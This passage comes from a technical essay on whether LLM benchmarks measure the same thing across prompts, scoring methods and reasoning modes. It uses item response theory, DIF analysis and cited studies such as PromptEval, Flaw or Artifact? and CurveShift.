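- A neural "pseudo-Siamese" estimator uses one network for the models and another for the items, and combines their outputs to predict each answer.

Across 18,000 simulation conditions, the classical methods could become too slow to use on large benchmarks. The methods that remained fast enough could give unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few models or when the models' abilities were not normally distributed. According to Bulut, the simulations recovered item parameters poorly with 30 models.

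An evaluator who only wants a ranking can check it against the models' average scores. If every model answers every item, the Rasch model ranks them in the same order as their averages, so a different order must come from the extra parameters of a more complex statistical model or from a failure of the fit. This check can't verify DIF, which is a claim about the items.

Testing a benchmark as a whole takes fewer models than testing its individual items. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared scores on two versions of a benchmark to test whether the new scores were the old ones plus a constant, which would give a slope of 1 when plotted against each other. Six models had scores on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro. On the log-odds scale the slope was 0.976, with a 95% interval from 0.793 to 1.159, so the data are consistent with a constant shift but also with considerable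 stretching or squeezing of the scale. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take 23 models in this case and 31 in another, assuming similar noise and a similar spread of scores. A few dozen models may therefore be enough to show that a condition stretches the scale, but too few to show reliably which items moved.

### Models are not a random sample

Significance tests that generalise beyond the models tested have a more basic problem. They are based on how much a result might have differed if other models had been drawn at random from the same population, but Sühr and colleagues point out that nobody has defined the population of language models or what a representative sample of it would be. When they wrote, the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face, listed about 4,500 models, but many derived from a very small number of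 pretrained models.

*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) analyzed 1,000 models from that leaderboard and found only 869 distinct checkpoints and 50 combinations of model family and size. The paper calls this redundancy harmless for item parameters, but that seems too optimistic for DIF tests. If the 50 groups were equally large and the item-specific strengths of models in the same group correlated at 0.3, the 1,000 models would provide about as much information about an item as 150 unrelated models.

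Related models also share training data and a developer's habits. *AI Cartography* (2026) attributed 8.6% of the variance in benchmark scores to who contributed the model and another 3.7% to particular combinations of contributor and benchmark. Developers preparing their models for different benchmarks could explain the 3.7%, but so could differences in general training data.

Sühr and colleagues argue that such preparation undermines invariance between models. Of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, 1,763 are on law and 303 are on chemistry. If fine-tuning raised a model's law score by 20 points, its overall score would rise by 2.5 points, but the same gain in chemistry would add only 0.4. They think it absurd to say that fine-tuning on law raises a model's "general intelligence", and conclude that evaluators can't assume invariance even between two language models.

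This objection applies less to comparisons between conditions, because each model serves as its own control. If extra training in law helps a model equally with and without reasoning, the effect cancels out, but it doesn't if the benefit depends on the condition. For example, a model that has memorised the answers to arithmetic items gains little from working them out, so including several such models would make reasoning look less useful for arithmetic than it is. One remedy that Sühr and colleagues mention is to fine-tune all the models on the test task before comparing them, so that they are equally prepared.

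Selection by developers can also make a new prompt look harmful when it isn't. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites evidence that selective reporting distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' preferences. Suppose a developer has ten equally good variants of a model, whose scores under the standard prompt vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. On average, the highest-scoring variant will be about 2.3 points above the common level. If the developer releases that variant and an evaluator tries a different prompt, the part of the lead that came from luck with the standard prompt disappears, and the new prompt looks harmful.

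Kearns is mainly concerned that ordinary factor analysis of benchmark scores often extracts a "capability" that mostly reflects model size. If recall and arithmetic each correlate at 0.9 with size and have nothing else in common, they will still correlate at 0.81 with each other. One factor would then account for most of the variation in both conditions, and the test might appear invariant mainly because bigger models do better at everything. It might not appear invariant among models of similar size. In Kearns's alternative, the "structured capabilities model", size influences capabilities, and capabilities influence scores with some measurement error. On Open LLM Leaderboard data, it fitted better than ordinary factor models by indices that reward simplicity. It also predicted results on new benchmarks more accurately than models based only on scaling laws.

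### Replies to the objection

An evaluator can check the method on simulated data that resemble the real data. The evaluator fits the item response model, treats the estimates as the truth, simulates answers for the same number of models and items, and repeats the analysis. Any items flagged in a simulation without DIF are false alarms, and adding shifts of a known size shows how many the test detects. Bulut ran a recovery check of this general kind and reports that Jiang and colleagues recommend it. Such a check can show that 30 models are too few, but a standard simulation treats the models as unrelated, so the evaluator has to add family resemblances to see what errors they cause.

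Clustered standard errors account for the resemblance between related models by treating families, not individual models, as independent. In an invented example, 30 models come from six families of five, and models in the same family respond identically. Reasoning makes an item easier by 2.0, 1.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1 logits in the six families, an average of 0.7. That average is 4.4 standard errors from zero if all 30 models are treated as independent, but only 1.8 (p ≈ 0.13) if the six families are. Two families account for nearly all of the effect, so the next step is to find out how their training differed from that of the other four.

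With only six families, even these standard errors are unreliable. A useful check is to repeat the analysis with one model per family, or leaving out each family in turn. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* similarly reports its model-level statistics both for all 1,000 models and after removing duplicates.

An evaluator can also describe only the models tested, without generalizing to a population. The claim "reasoning made this item 0.7 logits easier on average for these 30 models" doesn't require a random sample. It may be all that someone choosing among the 30 wants to know, but it provides little evidence about next year's models. Limiting conclusions to the tested models weakens a finding of invariance more than a finding of change. A clear change in relative difficulty among 30 models is enough to show that the benchmark isn't invariant for all models, but finding no change doesn't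 rule out a change in a model family that wasn't tested.

### Randomness between runs

A description of 30 models can still be wrong, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering correctly on each of 300 items in a 500-item benchmark, a 50% chance on another 100 and a 5% chance on the last 100. If an evaluator runs the benchmark twice without changing anything, about 88 items will switch between right and wrong, about half in each direction. If the second run had used a new prompt, the evaluator could easily mistake those switches for evidence that the prompt changed what the benchmark measures.

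Looking only at failures makes the mistake worse. The model fails about 160 items on the first run and will solve about 44 of them on the second, so a new scaffold with no effect would seem to fix more than a quarter of the failures. Running the original condition twice shows how many items change without a new scaffold. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes a similar check, comparing separate blocks of 5 to 25 repeated answers to the same item. Noise can also be mistaken for an interaction between model and scaffold. Bulut notes that with only one run per model in each scaffold, the part of the score that seems specific to the pair also contains run-to-run noise.

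More runs reduce this noise but do not remove the need for more models. The table below gives approximate standard errors for the average shift of one item across 30 unrelated models, assuming success rates near 50% and a true shift whose standard deviation between models is 1 logit.

| Runs per model in each condition | Error for these 30 models (logits) | Error for other models like them (logits) |
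|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

Ten runs remove most of the uncertainty about the 30 models. More runs can't reduce the error for other models below 0.18, and that minimum is higher if the 30 models come from six families.

Treating runs of one model as different examinees can also mislead. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a personality questionnaire 100 times and compared its answers with those of 470 people. Open-mindedness explained 36% of the variance in people's answers to an item about being inventive, but only about 6% across the GPT-4 runs. They conclude that the item can't measure the model's personality. But variation among runs of one model is different from variation among people. If a person with a stable personality took the test 100 times with no memory of it, their answers would also vary for reasons unrelated to open-mindedness.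 Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable.

Repeated runs are most useful for questions about a single model, which don't require a panel. They make success rates observable, and as the *Models* chapter explains, an evaluator can use those rates to test assumptions behind the Rasch model directly. One assumption is that if item 1 is easier than item 2 for one model, it is easier for every model. These rates also show whether the gap between two items changes with the condition. In the earlier example, reasoning raised the success rate on arithmetic from 27% to 65% and left recall at 73%. Running each item about 60 times in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting that change in relative difficulty in one model. Detecting a shift of 0.64 logits would take about 300 runs, even with success rates near 50%.

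## Does the wording or format of the prompt change what is measured?

The prompt is the easiest elicitation condition to vary, and researchers have varied it often. Evaluators usually run a whole benchmark with one template, a fixed text with a gap where each item is inserted. Changing the template often changes scores, and in studies of older models it often changes how models rank too. It is less clear whether it also makes some items harder or easier relative to others, because most researchers have published only averages and rankings.

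### How a prompt can affect some items more than others

The smallest prompt changes are to layout, such as replacing a colon with a line break or "Answer" with "ANSWER". They add no information about the question, but they can make a model less likely to answer in the form the scoring program expects. This lowers its score most on items where a correct answer can take many forms.

A paraphrase can change either the instructions or the items. Reworded instructions are the same for every item, but reworded items are each edited differently, so some will probably change more than others. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tested 23 models on questions rewritten either with synonyms or with rearranged sentences. Mistral Large scored 80.0% on the original MMLU questions, and its score changed by 9.4 points with synonyms and by 2.0 points with rearranged sentences. Some of the 9.4-point change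 could reflect changes in what the questions mean. The researchers told the rewriting model to keep technical terms, but if it missed one, a question about "consideration" in contract law could become one about "thoughtfulness".

Worked examples in the prompt can bias a model towards one answer. Raganato, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models*, gave 24 models 108 yes-or-no logic questions, each in four versions, with and without six solved examples. Accuracy generally fell with the examples. With them, the small model Gemma 1.1 2B scored 49.07% on all four versions, which is what a model would get by always choosing the less common answer. If examples make a model say "yes" more often, questions whose answer is "yes" become easier and the rest become harder.

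The order of the options can have a similar effect. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering any two-option question correctly, but a preference for the first option adds 0.5 to that option's log-odds. The model will be right 71% of the time when the correct option comes first and 48% of the time when it comes second. If the correct option comes first in half the questions, reversing the options leaves the average at 59%, but half the questions become one logit easier and the other half one logit harder. The strength of such preferences varies between models. When *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reversed the options in a survey question about attention to politics, the share of answers in one category changed by 10.6 points for a Mistral model but by no more than half a point for three others.

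### Early evidence on formatting and paraphrase

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, used a small grammar to generate equivalent layouts with different separators, spacing, capitals and option numbering. They applied ten random layouts to each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, keeping the wording and worked examples fixed. The median gap between the best and worst layout was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. This gap grows with the number of layouts tested. For ten draws from a normal distribution, it averages about three standard deviations, so a gap of 7.5 points corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 2.4 points.

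Prompt layout also changed which model scored higher. When LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one layout, the other led by at least 2 points in a second layout 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested whether rewording instructions changes how models rank. They used a language model to generate paraphrases, about 240 per task for one benchmark and 175 for another, and removed the bad ones by hand. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks and collected 6.5 million answers. To compare rankings they used Kendall's W, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order under every paraphrase and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. W was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple language tasks from the benchmark LMentry, and between 0.63 and 0.87 on 15 harder reasoning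 tasks. Because Mizrahi and colleagues tried each paraphrase on only 100 questions per task, chance probably explains some of the changes in order between closely matched models.

In one of their examples, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% on average but raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that some prompts are better than others regardless of the model. Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023), in *The language of prompting*, looked for a general rule by systematically varying mood, tense, modal verbs and synonyms across 550 prompts. Neither a prompt's length, nor how common its words were, nor how predictable its text was to the models generally explained the differences in accuracy.

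Some studies find smaller effects. Raganato and colleagues used four versions of their logic questions, including one with invented words for the shapes and one with the question negated. For most models, McNemar's test showed no significant difference between versions. But with 108 questions, the test can easily miss a moderate effect. If 20 answers change, the result is significant only if at least 15 change in the same direction. The test also measures only the net change, so a model that gained ten questions and lost ten others would appear unaffected.

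All these studies concern scores and rankings, both of which can change while the items keep their relative difficulties.

### A method that assumes the items stay the same

Testing hundreds of templates is expensive. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, proposed a cheaper method called PromptEval, which runs each template on a small sample of items and predicts the remaining answers. For one AI model at a time, it sets

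P(correct) = logistic(θₜ − bⱼ),

where θₜ belongs to template *t* and bⱼ to item *j*. This is the Rasch model with templates in place of examinees. A good template acts like a more able examinee and raises the log-odds of success by the same amount on every item. PromptEval therefore assumes that the relative difficulties of items are the same under every template. It has no term for a template that helps with arithmetic but not with recall. More elaborate versions calculate θₜ from features of the template, such as its punctuation, but still apply the same θₜ to every item.

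With as many answers as two ordinary runs of MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated how a model's scores were distributed across 100 templates. This doesn't confirm the assumption about items. If a template merely reversed the options in the two-option example above, PromptEval would estimate that the template had no effect and predict the average score almost perfectly, but it would be wrong about every item. The proof that its estimates converge on the true distribution doesn't confirm the assumption either, because it takes the equation above as given.

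Polo and colleagues also ran 15 open models on all of MMLU with 100 templates. Scores averaged over the benchmark's 57 subjects changed fairly little, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first under every template. But within a single subject, scores under the best and worst templates typically differed by about 10 points. The Stanford AIMS Lab warns that rankings often look stable only because a benchmark averages over many noisy items.

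### Errors in scoring

Some of the apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each, and scored the results in two ways. The conventional method for multiple-choice questions counts the option to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer. In the alternative, the model wrote its answer and a second model, the judge, compared it with the correct one.

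Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the conventional method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Random guessing among four options gives 25%, so under the worst template the option probabilities seem to have contained almost no information about what the model knew. That could happen if the template led the model to begin its answer with "The correct answer is" instead of a letter, because every letter would then have a tiny probability.

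Rankings became more consistent too. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates.

| Benchmark | Four open models, option probabilities | Same four models, judge | All seven models, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The last column adds three commercial models, and a wide range of ability makes any ranking more stable, so its results are less impressive than they look. When the judge scores the same four open models, the correlation on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is still only 0.50. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, a conventional program that recognises equivalent expressions did as well as the judge, with a correlation of 0.96 for both, so careful scoring matters more than using a language model to do it.

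These results weaken the early evidence but do not refute it. Sclar and colleagues mostly scored by option probabilities, and found even larger gaps when they required the output to begin with the exact answer. Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match on the BIG-bench tasks, but their least stable rankings came from LMentry, which has its own scoring program. A judge might not have stabilised the older models' results as much as it stabilised those of the newer models.

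A scoring error can easily be mistaken for DIF. In an invented example, a model answers two items correctly 80% of the time under each of two templates. The correct answers are "7" and "the United States". The second template leads the model to write whole sentences, and the scoring program then misses 5% of the correct answers to the first item and half of those to the second. Recorded success falls to 76% and 40%. The second item now looks 1.56 logits harder relative to the first, more than twice the 0.64 threshold for large DIF, although the model answers both correctly just as often as before. Testing more models won't expose the error if they all write whole sentences under the second template.

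The simplest way to check whether a shift comes from the scoring is to have people regrade the same written answers for the items that appear to have shifted. The graders shouldn't know which template produced each answer. If the shift remains, the models really did answer differently. It also helps to count, for each item and template, the answers that the scoring program couldn't match to any valid option. If a benchmark tests whether a model's output can feed directly into other software, however, a badly formatted answer is a real failure.

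When a model is scored by the probabilities it assigns to the answer options, there is no written answer to rescore, so the evaluator has to run the model again and have it write one. This changes both how the model answers and how its answers are scored, and the multiple-choice results of Hua and colleagues combine the two effects.

The wording of a judge's prompt can also affect scores. When Polo and colleagues gave a judge 100 different templates for rating open-ended answers, the ranking of four similar models changed in 36% of them. The judge in *Flaw or Artifact?* was given the correct answer, which made its task easier, and replacing it with a judge from another company made little difference. For ratings without a correct answer, *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats each wording of the judge's prompt as an item and estimates how much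 the ratings depend on the wording.

### Multiple choice and free response

Removing the options from a question changes more than its format, partly because the model can no longer guess among them. Suppose a model picks one of four options at random when it doesn't know the answer. If it solves one item 20% of the time without options and another 80% of the time, it will get them right 40% and 85% of the time with options. The gap between the two items shrinks from 2.77 logits to 2.14, although the model has used no new skill. An item response model with a guessing parameter can correct for this.

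The other differences affect which skill is tested. A model given four options for the solution to x³ − 4x = 105 can try each one and find that 5 works, while a model without options has to solve the equation. A model might also recognize "Canberra" in a list without being able to recall it. Options can also make an item harder by including a tempting wrong answer that the model wouldn't otherwise have considered. These effects vary by item, so there is little reason to expect items to keep their relative difficulty when the format changes.

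Scoring by option probabilities is also subject to surface-form competition, which Leidinger and colleagues describe. A model may give most of its probability to a correct wording that isn't among the answer options. If the correct option is "automobile" but the model would naturally say "car", the option's probability is misleadingly low. This problem doesn't arise when the answer has only one natural wording.

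Hua and colleagues included benchmarks of both kinds, but with different questions, and the models saw the options under both scoring methods. A direct test would give the same models the same questions with and without options, leave out questions that make no sense without them ("Which of the following is false?"), and have people check the written answers. If the relative difficulty of the questions still differed between formats after a correction for guessing, the two formats would be measuring different skills.

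### Frontier models on easy questions

The strongest models now make few mistakes on easy questions, which limits how much a new wording can change their average score. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 families of four questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Questions in a family need the same skill but differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the picture. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The five best were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. When a model had to answer every question in a family correctly four times out of four, the average fell to 86%.

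Much of that fall comes from requiring every answer in a family to be right. If a model always failed the same 3% of questions, scattered at random, it would get all four questions right in 0.97⁴, or 89%, of families. If it instead failed a random 3% of its tries, it would get all 16 tries right in only 61% of families. The best models' actual figure is close to 89%, so they mostly fail the same questions each time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

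The failures were often specific to one version of a question. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the question families with any failure had failures on only one of the four versions. Different models tended to fail on the same version. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three versions together had 11 in 324. With the models pooled, this version was about 4.3 logits harder than the others. Scoring errors are unlikely to explain much of this pattern in general, because a review of the failed answers found that only about 3% were arguably right.

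This is good evidence that a small edit can make a question much harder for many models, but some edits changed the correct answer or the picture, not just the wording, and mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers. The researchers also kept a new version only if at least one of seven models failed on it, so the benchmark overstates how often such edits cause errors. They didn't put the same items into several templates, so their results can't separate the effect of a template from the difficulty of an item.

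### Do templates change the relative difficulty of items?

Testing whether a prompt's wording or format changes what is measured requires running the same items under several templates and knowing how much results vary between runs of the same prompt. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* provides this baseline for Qwen3-8B by repeating identical prompts. Between separate sets of answers, the items' success rates had a rank correlation of at least 0.85 on all six benchmarks. For this model, a correlation of 0.6 between two templates would therefore suggest a change in what is measured, but 0.85 would not.

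For one model per benchmark, Hua and colleagues had people grade the answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Overall, 73% of the questions were answered correctly every time or incorrectly every time, with 88% on the factual benchmark SimpleQA but only 52% on GPQA Diamond. This criterion is strict, because a model with a 95% chance of answering a question correctly under each template would get it right all 12 times only 54% of the time. A shift in one model may not occur in others.

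The MMLU results of Polo and colleagues suggest that template effects depend on the items. If a template raised the log-odds of a correct answer equally on every item, a model's best template in law would also be its best in chemistry. Agreement between the template rankings in different subjects, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.45 for Gemma-7B-it and clearly lower for every other model. Random changes in borderline answers would also lower W, especially if the real differences between templates are small, so this evidence is weak.

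The most direct evidence comes from *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 University of Washington dissertation that treats each prompt configuration as a group in a differential item functioning (DIF) analysis. It covers five open models and 6,005 configurations, which vary features such as the order and formatting of the options. Its statistical model, PrismEval, estimates an overall effect for each prompt feature and allows that effect to differ for individual tasks. Scores depended strongly on the prompt, and some models were more sensitive than others, but only a small set of tasks shifted in difficulty beyond the overall effects. The dissertation attributes these shifts to ambiguity in the tasks.

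That result suggests that changes of this kind mostly produce a common shift, with a few exceptions. But it comes from only five models, and the same tasks might not shift for others. PromptEval's public MMLU data would allow a broader test, with 15 models and about 21 million graded answers. An analyst could add a term for each combination of template and item, estimate the terms from ten of the models, and check whether they improve predictions for the other five.

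## Does reasoning before answering change which questions are hard?

There is a clear reason to expect reasoning, unlike a change of layout or wording, to help some items more than others. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. If it answers 17 × 24 immediately, it must do the whole multiplication within that amount, but if it first writes 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, it can read those results back and add them. A recall item has no intermediate results to write down, so reasoning should help less.

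This account predicts that reasoning will make an item easier in proportion to the number of steps it requires. Multi-step items should become much easier, one-step items slightly easier, and recall items no easier. The gap between arithmetic and recall would shrink, as with the arithmetic-only gain in the first section.

### Gains by type of task

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. The table gives some of their results for text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3. The last column treats each dataset as a single item.

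| Dataset | Direct answer | Step by step | Change (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (sums with several steps) | 17.7% | 78.7% | +2.84 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10.4% | 40.7% | +1.78 |
| AddSub (simpler sums) | 72.2% | 69.6% | −0.13 |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8% | 64.6% | −0.19 |

MultiArith was 2.5 logits harder than AddSub without reasoning, but about half a logit easier with it. In a test that mixed the two, the relative difficulty of the questions would have changed a great deal.

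Some of the other gains came from how answers were scored. On Coin Flip, a set of yes-or-no questions, reasoning raised accuracy from 12.8% to 91.4%, although guessing alone should give about 50%. When Kojima and colleagues changed the phrase that asks for the final answer, accuracy without reasoning was 53.8%. On StrategyQA, also yes-or-no, the same change turned a 42-point gain from reasoning into a 2-point loss. With either phrase, reasoning reverses which of MultiArith and AddSub is harder.

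Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) later found the same pattern more widely in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, which collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%. They also tested 14 models on 20 datasets. On MMLU, up to 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. That figure slightly overstates how much of the gain came from mathematical questions, because a question could count as mathematical even if the only equation was one the model wrote while answering.

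To test whether reasoning helps with planning or execution, Sprague and colleagues had models turn each problem into a formal plan, such as a short Python program. The models then either gave the plan's result at once or worked through it step by step. Having a plan didn't account for most of the gain from reasoning. The models also needed to write out the execution, and a Python interpreter usually executed the plan better than they did. This fits the idea that written reasoning helps mainly by letting a model store intermediate results.

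*What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) reports a similar gradient for Jev, a model that chooses an answer in a single pass without writing out its reasoning. Jev's accuracy fell from 99% on items that need fewer than 250 tokens of thinking to 50% on those that need more than 4,000. Qwen3.8-27B stayed above 94% with thinking on, but it is a different model, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

### Facts that take some thinking to recall

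The prediction about stored facts has held up less well. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that reasoning let models answer simple factual questions that they could hardly ever answer without it. Its experiments point to two causes. Extra tokens give the model more computation regardless of their content, and writing down related facts helps it retrieve the right one. But invented facts in the reasoning made a wrong final answer more likely.

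*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that a "think step-by-step" cue raised GPT-OSS-20B's scores on two sets of factual questions by only 1.1 and 1.3 points. This model reasons with or without the cue, so the result compares two kinds of reasoning, not reasoning with answering directly.

Given these results, simple factual questions are riskier anchor items than they seemed. If reasoning makes recall 0.5 logits easier and arithmetic 1.6 logits easier, an analyst who anchors on recall will report a shift of only 1.1 logits for arithmetic and none for recall.

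Models may not need to write the steps out either. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) adjusted a model's internal state once before it gave a short answer. Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on 25 tasks rose from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for chain of thought. However, they calculated each adjustment from the model's own reasoning on the same question, using the states that led to the correct answer. The experiment shows that a suitable internal state exists, but not that the model could have reached it unaided.

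### Do harder questions gain more?

If hard questions need more steps, they should gain more from reasoning. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought*, found this pattern with four models on nine datasets. Chain of thought helped a lot on the hardest questions and did little on the easiest, where it sometimes lowered accuracy. But they defined a hard question as one that models usually got wrong without chain of thought, which partly guarantees the result. A question with a success rate of 95% can gain at most 5 percentage points. And if they used the same answers both to sort the questions and to measure accuracy without chain of thought, questions that models got wrong by bad luck would appear to improve on any new attempt.

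Malik (2024), in *Lost in the Logic*, used difficulty ratings from a preparation site for the LSAT, the American law school admission test. On one type of logic game, chain of thought helped GPT-3.5 with easy questions but may have hurt it on hard ones, possibly because errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time. Reasoning might therefore help most with questions that take an intermediate number of steps, and the best number would depend on the model.

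### One model with reasoning on and off

*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested Claude with and without reasoning on grammatically complex sentences. At the sixth level of complexity, reasoning raised accuracy on hard questions from 18.0% to 58.8% (1.87 logits) when the sentence described something plausible, and from 15.6% to 60.8% (2.13 logits) when it didn't. Claude gained more on implausible sentences, but Gemini and DeepSeek gained more on plausible ones. Reasoning may therefore change the relative difficulty of the same items in opposite directions for different models.

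*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave a model 400 legal multiple-choice questions and compared its answers with and without an instruction to reason. With the question visible, accuracy rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, which was significant on a McNemar test. With only the options visible, it rose from 34.3% to 38.8%, which wasn't significant. The paper concludes that reasoning needs a question to work on. That is plausible, but with 400 items the difference between the two gains (0.38 and 0.19 logits) could easily be chance.

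The overall benefit of reasoning also varies between models, which can change their ranking. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) measured how many list entries a model can handle, using 90 models or versions with reasoning on and off. The median change was zero, but capacity rose by more than half in seven and fell by more than a third in two.

### When "off" does not mean off

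All these comparisons depend on what the model does when reasoning is off. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) turned off the thinking mode of six models, or set it to its minimum, and had another model check whether the visible answers still contained steps of inference. They then repeated the test, instructing the models to answer "directly without any reasoning".

| Type of answer | Visible inference, thinking off | With the strict instruction |
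|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 46% | 5% |
| Open-ended | 99.7% | 62% |

The strict instruction lowered accuracy by about 15 points on the open-ended tasks, which were mathematics problems, but made almost no difference on yes-or-no questions. The type of answer matters independently of the subject. Lei and colleagues rewrote numerical multiple-choice questions so that Qwen3-32B, with thinking off, only had to say whether a proposed answer was right. The share of answers with visible inference fell from 87% to 37%.

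The problem also affects items within a single benchmark. On MMLU with thinking off, Qwen3-32B still reasoned visibly in 60% of its answers on science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), but in only 4% on the humanities. Because much of the reasoning remains in STEM, where it matters most, comparing "on" with "off" will understate the change in relative difficulty.

In the running example, reasoning raises the arithmetic score from 27% to 65%, a shift of 1.62 logits. If the model reasons anyway in 60% of its supposedly direct answers, its score with reasoning "off" will be about 50%. The apparent shift is then 0.6 logits, just below the ETS threshold for large DIF.

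Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured this problem with 29 open models. In one condition, they asked for only the final answer. In another, they wrote the opening of the answer for the model and stopped it after 16 more tokens. In the first condition, 43% of answers on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, ran past 16 tokens. About two-thirds of those answers contained reasoning.

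Models also wrote long answers more often on harder questions. The odds of a long answer rose by 11% for each 10-point increase in how often the other models failed the question. The "direct" condition therefore includes more unrequested reasoning on hard questions, which again hides some of the change.

The choice of direct condition affects which models seem to benefit from reasoning. With reasoning, Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, scored 2.7 points higher on MATH-500 than when it was asked to be brief, but 16.0 points higher than when Ariel and colleagues cut its answers short. When the 29 models were compared in pairs, switching between the two direct conditions changed which model gained more in about a fifth of the pairs. Changing the prompt template changed it in only 4% to 8%.

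When Lei and colleagues forced short answers from four models by writing the opening of each answer, accuracy on open-ended tasks fell from 84% to 33%. Some responses had reasoning inside the answer box or a corrected answer after it, but the scoring counted only the first box. Part of the fall may therefore come from the interruption rather than the lack of reasoning. To check whether items have shifted, an analyst should run both direct conditions and see whether the same items stand out.

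### CurveShift: newer models and hard problems

Another approach is to compare models from before and after developers began training them to reason. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether newer models do better on hard problems than their results on easier ones would predict. It separates older from newer models at September 2024, when OpenAI released its reasoning model o1-preview.

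The first analysis covers agent tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Each task has an estimate of how long it takes a skilled person. The table shows how fast success rates rose on three groups of tasks, in percentage points per year.

| Time for a person | Before | After | After, predicted from one rising ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 10 | about 0 | 2 |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 6 | 37 | 39 |
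| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 13 |

A Rasch model in which ability rises and task difficulties stay fixed predicts most of the apparent shift in progress toward harder tasks. As AI models improve, success rates on easy tasks reach their ceiling, while those on harder tasks move from near 0% into the middle range, where they rise fastest. Only the longest tasks improved clearly more than the Rasch model predicted.

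That remaining surplus is hard to interpret, because newer models nearly always ran in newer scaffolds. Meng and colleagues therefore turned to LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems that models answer without a scaffold. They had results for 66 models on 1,055 problems, which people had labelled easy (322), medium (383) or hard (350). The analysis went as follows:

1. Estimate each model's ability θᵢ from the easy and medium problems alone, then freeze it, so that results on hard problems can't affect it.
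2. On the hard problems, fit log-odds of success = αθᵢ + cⱼ + δGᵢ, where cⱼ sets the level for problem *j*, and Gᵢ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones.
3. Fix α, the discrimination of hard problems relative to the others, at several values, and estimate the surplus δ for each.

With α = 1, meaning that hard problems discriminate as sharply as the rest, δ was 0.45. Errors in the frozen abilities bias this estimate slightly upwards. Meng and colleagues measured the bias by planting known effects in simulated data, and the corrected value is 0.40, enough to raise a success rate of 18% on hard problems to about 25%. A Mantel-Haenszel comparison, which doesn't assume a logistic curve, also favoured newer models, with an odds ratio of 1.84.

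Meng and colleagues had to fix the discrimination, α, because they couldn't separate it from the surplus, δ, with their data. Suppose newer models are on average 2 logits more able than older ones. If hard problems have a discrimination of 1.2, newer models will lead by 2.4 logits on them. A discrimination of 1 plus a surplus of 0.4 gives the same lead. The two explanations differ in their predictions only for strong older models and weak newer ones, and there are few of either. When Meng and colleagues tried to estimate α and δ together, even the sign of δ depended on the starting values they used.

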